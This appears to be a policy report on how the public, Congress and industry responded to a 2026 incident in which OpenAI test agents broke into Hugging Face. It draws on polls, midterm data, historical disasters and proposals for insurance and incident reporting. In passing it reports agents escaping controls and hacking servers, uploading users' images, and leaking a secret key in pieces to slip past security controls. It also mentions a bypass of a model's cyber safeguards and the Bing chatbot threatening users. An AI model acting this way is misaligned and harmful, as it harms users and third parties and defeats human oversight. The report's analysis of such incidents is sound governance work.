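The share saying "too fast" fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among independents. Each group contained only a few hundred people, so neither change is strong evidence without a third poll. An earlier YouGov poll, on 9–11 May, found 71% saying "too fast", but it is not a useful baseline because its answers add up to 100% with no one unsure. Comparing against it would show an eight-point fall that probably comes mostly from the different answer choices.

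The July poll may also have come too early for the news to spread, but Quinnipiac University released a later one. In March, 55% of the 1,397 adults it telephoned expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, put the figure at 53% and described it as little changed. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

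By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern. In its poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This could be consistent with Quinnipiac's result, since people can worry more about the risks of AI in general without expecting more harm in their daily lives. But by September people had heard about much more than one breach, including job losses and data centres being built near their homes, so a rise that month would be hard to attribute to runaway agents.

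No two of these polls asked the same question about losing control of AI, which would have been the most useful comparison. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 84% agreed the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should ensure it was addressed. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The 11-point difference does not establish that concern fell after the breach, because the polls used different questions, samples and methods.

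The same caution applies to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which can't establish a trend by itself. It reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which questioned 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. This is very close to both of YouGov's figures, which makes it less likely that YouGov's volunteers were unusual.

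Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* draws on a non-random sample of 5,154 adults questioned between 5 July and 1 August, before and after the 21 July announcement. Of those surveyed, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation. The share of people angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, but Rutgers combined the interviews from before and after the announcement, so the anger could have built up entirely before the breach.

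Rutgers also found that Democrats' confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%, leaving the overall figure at 46%. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans). If support for regulation also splits along party lines, safety laws will be more vulnerable to changes of government.

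### How people react when they hear about it

In August, YouGov described incidents like the Hugging Face breach to people in Britain and asked who was most to blame. Most (56%) chose the company that built the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company whose systems were breached. Asked about remedies, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

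YouGov gave no earlier British figures, so this poll shows what Britons thought of the incidents but not whether their views had changed. It also doesn't show whether they want strict liability or would make only careless companies pay.

The research firm Engagious tested persuasion more directly, to find effective arguments for AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to a script. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach,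 and participants who heard it found catastrophic risk much more believable.

The account of the breach was one of several changes to the script. Engagious also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. A proper experiment would have changed one thing at a time and assigned people to the scripts at random. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country, and this study aimed to find a message that worked.

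Most participants had not heard of the breach before they arrived, three to four weeks after OpenAI's admission. This incidental finding is probably the study's most useful, because it offers a simple explanation for the flat polls. Hearing about the breach can change how people think about AI, but many people had not heard about it. Officials and specialists had followed it closely, so in this respect the breach was much more of a focusing event for them than for the public.

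In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners therefore did not need the breach to win support for the rules, but they lacked a way to make people prioritize them.

### Support and salience in the midterm elections

Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, and in particular whether it affects their vote. It can be low even when support is very high. In September Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But people can support a policy in a poll without voting on it, and a senator who ignores that 86% loses few votes if few of them choose a candidate based on the issue.

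The elections on 3 November gave no sign that AI had become a leading issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including health care, the war with Iran and AI. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all fifty states, so sampling error is not a major concern.

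Polls before the election gave similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' main priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute had found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. They may still be right, but their prediction doesn't show that they would vote based on AI themselves.

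Data centres were the exception. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, and large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed local construction backed the winner, Sherrod Brown. It is uncertain how many votes the issue changed, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats opposed them, compared with 54% of Republicans.

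The breach did not cause this opposition. Annenberg found that the share of Americans against a new data centre in their area had risen before OpenAI's admission, from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. People who live near a data centre can attend planning meetings and blame it for their electricity bills, while very few voters have a comparable connection to Hugging Face's servers.

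Opposition to data centres could help people who want rules for agents. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose no rules. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and other requirements, support for the ban fell to 38% and 47% chose the regulated option. The requirements included retraining for workers, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from concern about safety.

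Low salience may also make preemption less politically risky. Only 16% of voters in the institute's poll would stop states from regulating AI, but members of Congress may lose little support by voting to override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, especially if most voters never hear about the vote. Neither party has much of a reputation to defend on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

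### Whether attention faded

Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests that public interest would fall after the summer's events. Weekly counts of news stories or online searches would be the natural way to test this. Opinion polls are a poor substitute because people can stop following a story and still give the same answer about regulation.

The 2026 incidents are also a poor test of the theory because related news kept coming. The AP-NORC interviews began on 24 September, the day before OpenAI paused its frontier training and disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites. The Medicare breach became public that same week. Polls from late September therefore measure opinion during a new wave of coverage and cannot show how much people remembered from July.

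Annenberg's panel is well suited to tracking public attitudes before and after AI incidents because it asks how much people have heard about AI. In the spring, 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 76% in the summer. Questioning the same people again after several incidents could also show whether repeated incidents fatigue them, which research on data breaches never properly settled.

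### Use of AI and agents

People can worry about a technology and use it anyway, as AAA's surveys and Waymo's growth showed with driverless cars. Rutgers found that 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Half of all adults said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

Annenberg found the opposite trend over a shorter period. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Near-daily use fell most among people under 30, from 25% to 14%, so school and university holidays may explain some of the drop. The breach can't explain it, because the survey ended before OpenAI's admission. A fair test of whether people cut back after the admission would compare the same months in different years.

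Neither survey separates agents from chatbots or extends far enough into the autumn to capture a reaction, so neither shows whether people and businesses used agents less after the incidents. Any drop may well have been small, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal tests, and customers could reasonably think that the product they were paying for was different. Many people also have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, and 31% said their job required it.

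## Whether AI failures will follow the pattern of earlier disasters

The Hugging Face breach barely changed national polls, and by early December 2026 it had led to no new safety duty for American developers. Some AI safety specialists had expected such a public failure to have much more effect, while others had predicted for years that little would happen. The two groups disagree about what a warning shot can achieve, and about whether AI is similar enough to medicines, stock markets and cars for the history of those industries to be a guide.

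### The dispute over warning shots

People who expect warning shots to work argue that a public failure makes the danger less abstract. A legislator can dismiss loss of control as science fiction until an AI system harms a specific victim. After a public failure, worried officials also know that others have seen it, so none of them has to risk ridicule by raising the danger first. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

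Chernobyl is the best historical example for those who expect a major AI failure to lead to lasting safety reform. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and fallout spread across Europe. Five months later, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on mutual assistance in dealing with them. Even a near miss can lead to agreements. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

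A recent AI incident also prompted a government response. The Trump administration took office intending to dismantle AI regulation, but it became alarmed in April 2026 when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. In June, Amazon found a way around the cyber safeguards on Fable, the public version. The government imposed export controls on both models, which forced Anthropic to disable them for everyone, including its own staff. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. Even a reluctant administration acted within days of seeing the danger demonstrated, but the pullback was brief because it left no binding requirements in place.

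Sceptics reply that calling an event a warning shot is a judgment, and people can refuse to make it. Because the worst did not happen, anyone who wants to can conclude that the danger was exaggerated. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. Microsoft restricted it, and people shared its messages as jokes.

The cause of a failure may also be unclear. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Without OpenAI's admission five days later, the public might have remembered the breach as an ordinary hack.

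People who agree on the facts can draw opposite lessons. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack because leading American models refused to examine malicious code. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions, but Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict such models. Nvidia responded within a week of OpenAI's admission by launching an industry alliance, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

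The sceptics' strongest evidence is that even real disasters can fail to produce strong reforms. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and governments then spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement that has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

The two sides' views are closer than their slogans. Most sceptics accept that a shock can help campaigners who have already explained the risk and drafted a remedy, as Kingdon and Birkland would also expect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, called recent events "wake-up moments" for American regulators but did not expect the breach alone to bring regulation. The two sides disagree mainly about how much work people should do before the next failure.

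It is also hard to guess which failure will lead to reform. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, who told a conference that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". His panel considered cyberattacks that use AI, harm to children, and failures in infrastructure such as banks. The event that brings strong AI rules may have nothing to do with runaway agents.

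### ChatGPT as a policy window

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. The release opened a policy window, although it had not caused a disaster and so was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. In 2023 thousands of people signed open letters about AI risk, Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

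Much of this was weak or temporary. The Bletchley declaration was not legally binding, and Trump revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after it was signed. The main binding result was the European Union's AI Act, which had been under discussion since April 2021. Legislators expanded its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, much as Congress added premarket review to a pending bill in 1938. Those rules have applied only since August 2025, so it is too early to know whether they will last.

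American officials had paid little attention to AI accidents before ChatGPT. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 AI policy documents that the federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Its definition of a focusing event was looser than Birkland's and included technical advances and military competition. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, but only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Self-driving car crashes hardly appeared, although the Tempe crash happened in the middle of the period.

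Schiff coded the documents alone. They came mostly from the executive branch, so Congress may have paid more attention to accidents. But his results fit what happened with ChatGPT and Mythos. New abilities have attracted more official attention to AI than failures have.

### Model releases and rulemaking

A common objection to using older disasters as a guide is that AI changes faster than governments can write rules. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol widely available on 9 July 2026. By the end of November it had also released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly one major release every two months. The table compares that pace with how long governments took to respond to earlier events.

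| Event | First major rule or law | Time taken | Releases in that time at OpenAI's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Pilot circuit breakers | 5 weeks | 0 or 1 |
| *Washington Post* story on thalidomide | 1962 drug amendments | 87 days | 1 |
| Sulfanilamide deaths | 1938 drug act | 8 months | 4 |
| Equifax breach | Free credit freezes | 8 months | 4 |
| Exxon Valdez spill | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | 8 |
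| Withdrawal of Vioxx | 2007 drug safety law | 3 years | 18 |
| Tempe crash | Federal crash reporting order | 39 months | 19 |

OpenAI took about a year to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6. At that pace, a law that took as long as the one after Vioxx would arrive about three model generations after the failure that prompted it, though version numbers are a crude measure of progress.

How quickly AI progress makes a rule obsolete depends on what the rule requires. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a drug was safe, and that requirement still works for drugs nobody had imagined then. A duty to report AI incidents within 72 hours would last just as well, but a rule that listed approved sandbox designs could be obsolete before it took effect. Rapid progress therefore favours general duties, enforced by an agency that can update the details. It may also lead to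 more failures, and so to more opportunities for reform.

### Rivalry with China

A country that holds back on AI can lose its lead over a rival, as senators argued at the September hearing. Drug regulation had a similar effect, since some useful medicines reached Britain years before the United States. But a late medicine rarely threatens national security. Foreign drug companies also had to follow American rules to sell in the United States, while Chinese developers can train models without selling anything there.

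Chernobyl is the best counterexample to the view that rivalry prevents agreement on safety, because Cold War rivals agreed on rules within months. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the technical staff to draft the treaties, and AI has no comparable body. The treaties were also easy to accept because they required governments to share information but not to close any reactors. Similarly, rivalry with China is a strong argument against a long pause in AI development but a much weaker one against incident reports or outside inspections.

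Competition with China may also be partly a convenient argument against regulating AI. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 of Schiff's 63 documents, and geopolitics in only four. American officials were reluctant to burden the AI industry before competition with China became the usual reason.

### Who holds the evidence

Companies also knew more than their regulators in earlier disasters. Cruise had the video of its accident, Merck had the data on Vioxx, and Knight had its own server records. But officials can demand more from drug companies, which must hand over trial results before selling a drug, than from AI developers, which can train and test a model without telling anyone. Csernatoni (2026) writes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that developers retain considerable power to define both the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them.

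OpenAI's safety policy, for example, promises to "halt further development" of any model with critical capabilities until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Platformer asked OpenAI in July whether the model behind the breach had reached that level. The company did not answer, and outsiders could not check for themselves.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside testers. A legislature could remove this opacity more easily than any other claimed difference from earlier disasters.

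### Failures too large to learn from

Aviation became safe through a long series of crashes, each of which left other people alive to investigate. Some researchers think an AI system that escaped human control could kill everyone, and nothing guarantees that a smaller disaster would come first. If they are right, the usual pattern of harm followed by reform might never begin.

Small failures are common. Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. OpenAI has separately disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. In another case, an agent published a secret access key in pieces to get it past security controls. Engineers can learn a lot from these incidents, whether or not politicians notice them. But many small failures are weak evidence of how likely an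 enormous one is, and a company that fixes each of them may become overconfident.

The history of nuclear weapons gives only modest support to the more hopeful argument that leaders will act early because their own lives are at risk, as they would be in a nuclear war. After 1945 both superpowers said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on terms. They set up a hotline and signed a test ban only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them.

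### When the response is a bad one

A disaster may lead to a rule that does more harm than good. Passing a rule quickly is much more dangerous when it was also drafted quickly. The 1962 drug amendments passed in 87 days and worked reasonably well because Senator Kefauver's staff had spent years on them.

Rules can also protect large companies from competition. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Evidence from the drug industry gives his argument some support, since costly trials kept out smaller rivals. California tried to avoid this by applying SB 53's main duties only to large developers. The danger seems greater with a proposal for an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, which the White House was reviewing in July. The largest developers would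 have the most staff to help write the body's standards.

Governments may also use their powers for purposes they weren't meant for. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, but in June they also cut off American customers' access to Fable. An official who can cut off access for safety reasons could also do it to punish a company.

AI policy researchers sometimes compare these risks to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A group of officials and writers had advocated removing Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s, without much success. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacks made hostile states seem far more threatening, and this group gained influence. Although the public had not been demanding an invasion, the US government invaded over weapons that turned out not to exist, then managed the occupation badly. Similarly, an AI disaster might strengthen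 whichever faction seems to have been right about the danger, and that faction might then pursue an older plan with little connection to the event.

One criticism of the Iraq analogy is that it leaves out oil, and with it the role of material interests. Another is that the case doesn't support the lesson that people should prepare better plans, because the State Department had prepared detailed plans for postwar Iraq and the officials in charge largely ignored them. A third is that the example is selective. Kefauver's allies similarly used thalidomide to pass a bill they already wanted, and few people now regret the result. Whether this kind of opportunism does harm depends mostly on how good the existing plan is.

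### How AI becomes a party issue

A safety rule is more likely to survive an election if both parties accept it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how American state legislators approached AI before ChatGPT. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey, and 129 replied. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on method, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation.

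The researchers also followed four sets of bills that became law.

| State and subject | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, software that assesses defendants before trial (2019) | Sponsors dropped a requirement to prove the software unbiased and kept public access to its workings | Unanimous |
| Illinois, AI in job interviews (2019, amended 2021) | First notice and consent, then reports on applicants' race | Both parties, then some Republican opposition |
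| Colorado, AI in insurance (2021) | Insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups | Party line |
| Colorado, facial recognition (2022) | Six academics supported limits on police and schools | Some Republican support |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which policy area the bill falls under. Sponsors can sometimes avoid a fight by moving a bill to a friendlier policy area, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Businesses that AI threatens can also help sponsors. The trade body for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill because the software could reduce demand for bail.

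Bipartisan support for a mild rule can break down when somebody tries to strengthen it, because Republicans may have accepted the rule to prevent a stricter one, while Democrats saw it as a first step. Support broke down this way in Illinois, even though the 2021 amendment required only reports and had no enforcement provisions.

Only about 2% of the legislators replied, the case studies leave out bills that failed, and the results are old for a fast-moving subject. Still, the results suggest that runaway agents are a promising subject for bipartisan cooperation, because neither party is identified with the issue yet. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on it together. A reporting requirement should also divide the parties less than a new agency would.

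### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open. That incident caused no serious damage, and no effective warning about it reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

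The accident hurt every American nuclear company. Regulators tightened their rules, costs rose, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how operators realised they were "hostages of each other", a phrase from Joseph Rees's history of the industry. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

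In December 1979, nuclear plant operators founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses, which addresses the failure to share lessons after Davis-Besse. It gives each operator a report card and recommendations. It relies mostly on peer pressure, because executives don't want their counterparts at other companies to see them as the industry's weak point.

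INPO can also put stronger pressure on operators. Trout reports that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. Operators also buy insurance from a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL insures only INPO members and considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can raise an operator's premiums.

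INPO has now lasted 47 years, although no law created it. The threat of stricter regulation gave operators a reason to keep it credible. For most of INPO's early history, operators were also local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost nothing by sharing safety methods with each other. After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded an association modeled partly on INPO.

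Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But government regulators were also improving training and emergency planning in the same years, so INPO wasn't responsible for all the gains in safety.

### Whether AI companies share a fate

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks AI developers are in a similar position because one company's disaster could destroy public trust in all of them. Each therefore has a reason to leave caution to the others. Even if every developer meant well, having more developers would raise the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model by mistake. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a dangerous release is 5% with one developer, 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵), and 40% with ten.

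The events of 2026 give only limited support to the idea that AI developers share a fate. After the breach, security researcher Jake Williams asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. A customer who agreed could switch to Anthropic or Google. Cruise's collapse likewise left Waymo with less competition. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a company trains its models. Competition law can also make it risky for rivals to agree on limits.

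The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, lacks the backing of an insurer like the nuclear industry's NEIL or a regulator that can revoke licences. A catastrophe might make developers feel that one company's accident could hurt them all, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. Legislators could create some of that feeling sooner by making developers share the cost of a disaster, but the nuclear record suggests this would not be enough. From 1975, federal law required all nuclear operators to help pay for a very large accident anywhere in the country, yet they set up an effective inspection body only after Three Mile Island.

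### Insurance as regulation

Insurers can act as private regulators by inspecting a company, charging more for bad practices or refusing to cover it. But insurance also reduces a company's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Insurance improves safety only if the first effect is larger.

Trout expects that to be most likely for catastrophes that would cost more than a company owns. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected loss is $300 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $400 million removing the risk, even though that would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. If the law required it to buy $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be another $200 million. Removing the risk would then save the developer $500 million, which is more than the $400 million it would spend.

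The example assumes that the insurer can tell whether the safeguard works, which is doubtful for a technology this new. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only on paper and hide information. Nuclear operators' liability insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

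Insurance also depends on liability law, since a company has little reason to insure against claims it will never have to pay. Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make developers answerable for their systems in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Rossini (2026) also finds important gaps in the law, especially for the companies that build models, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

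Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. That approach needs laws that allow lawsuits to succeed, and Congress has two proposals. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers strictly liable for harm.

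If Congress did require insurance, the rule would quickly gain defenders. Insurers would earn premiums from it and could lobby against repeal.

### What an incident report should cover

Reporting duties have a mixed record. The federal order on driverless car crashes has lasted, but the 2022 cyber incident law still applies to no one. For AI, the main difficulty is defining an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing definitions. The EU's AI Act counts an event as serious only once it has caused harm, such as a death or a major disruption of infrastructure. New York adopted California's definition, which also mostly requires harm. Some public databases include near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for monitoring them in AI.

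*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. Two features of the criteria are especially relevant to agents. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, qualify for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, much as the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The criteria also group small incidents that have the same cause, as European financial rules do. OpenAI's 53 image uploads might each look trivial but would count as one larger problem.

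These tests have limits. The researchers chose the cases and judged the results themselves. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified for immediate escalation, but a test case in which an autonomous agent pursued the wrong goals received only an alert.

Even a rule with a good definition can fail to cover an incident if it applies at the wrong stage. The California report recommended a reporting system for models already in use, and Sidhu and colleagues limit their monitoring guidelines to the same stage. A rule based on either would probably not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were in an internal test. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" for this reason.

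The reporting deadline matters as much as the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's staff found the compromised package server on 5 July, six days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. If that near miss had been reportable, a 15-day limit like California's would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. Officials might not have acted on the report in the three days before the break-in began, but someone at OpenAI would have had to work out what the agents had been doing on the server in order to write it.
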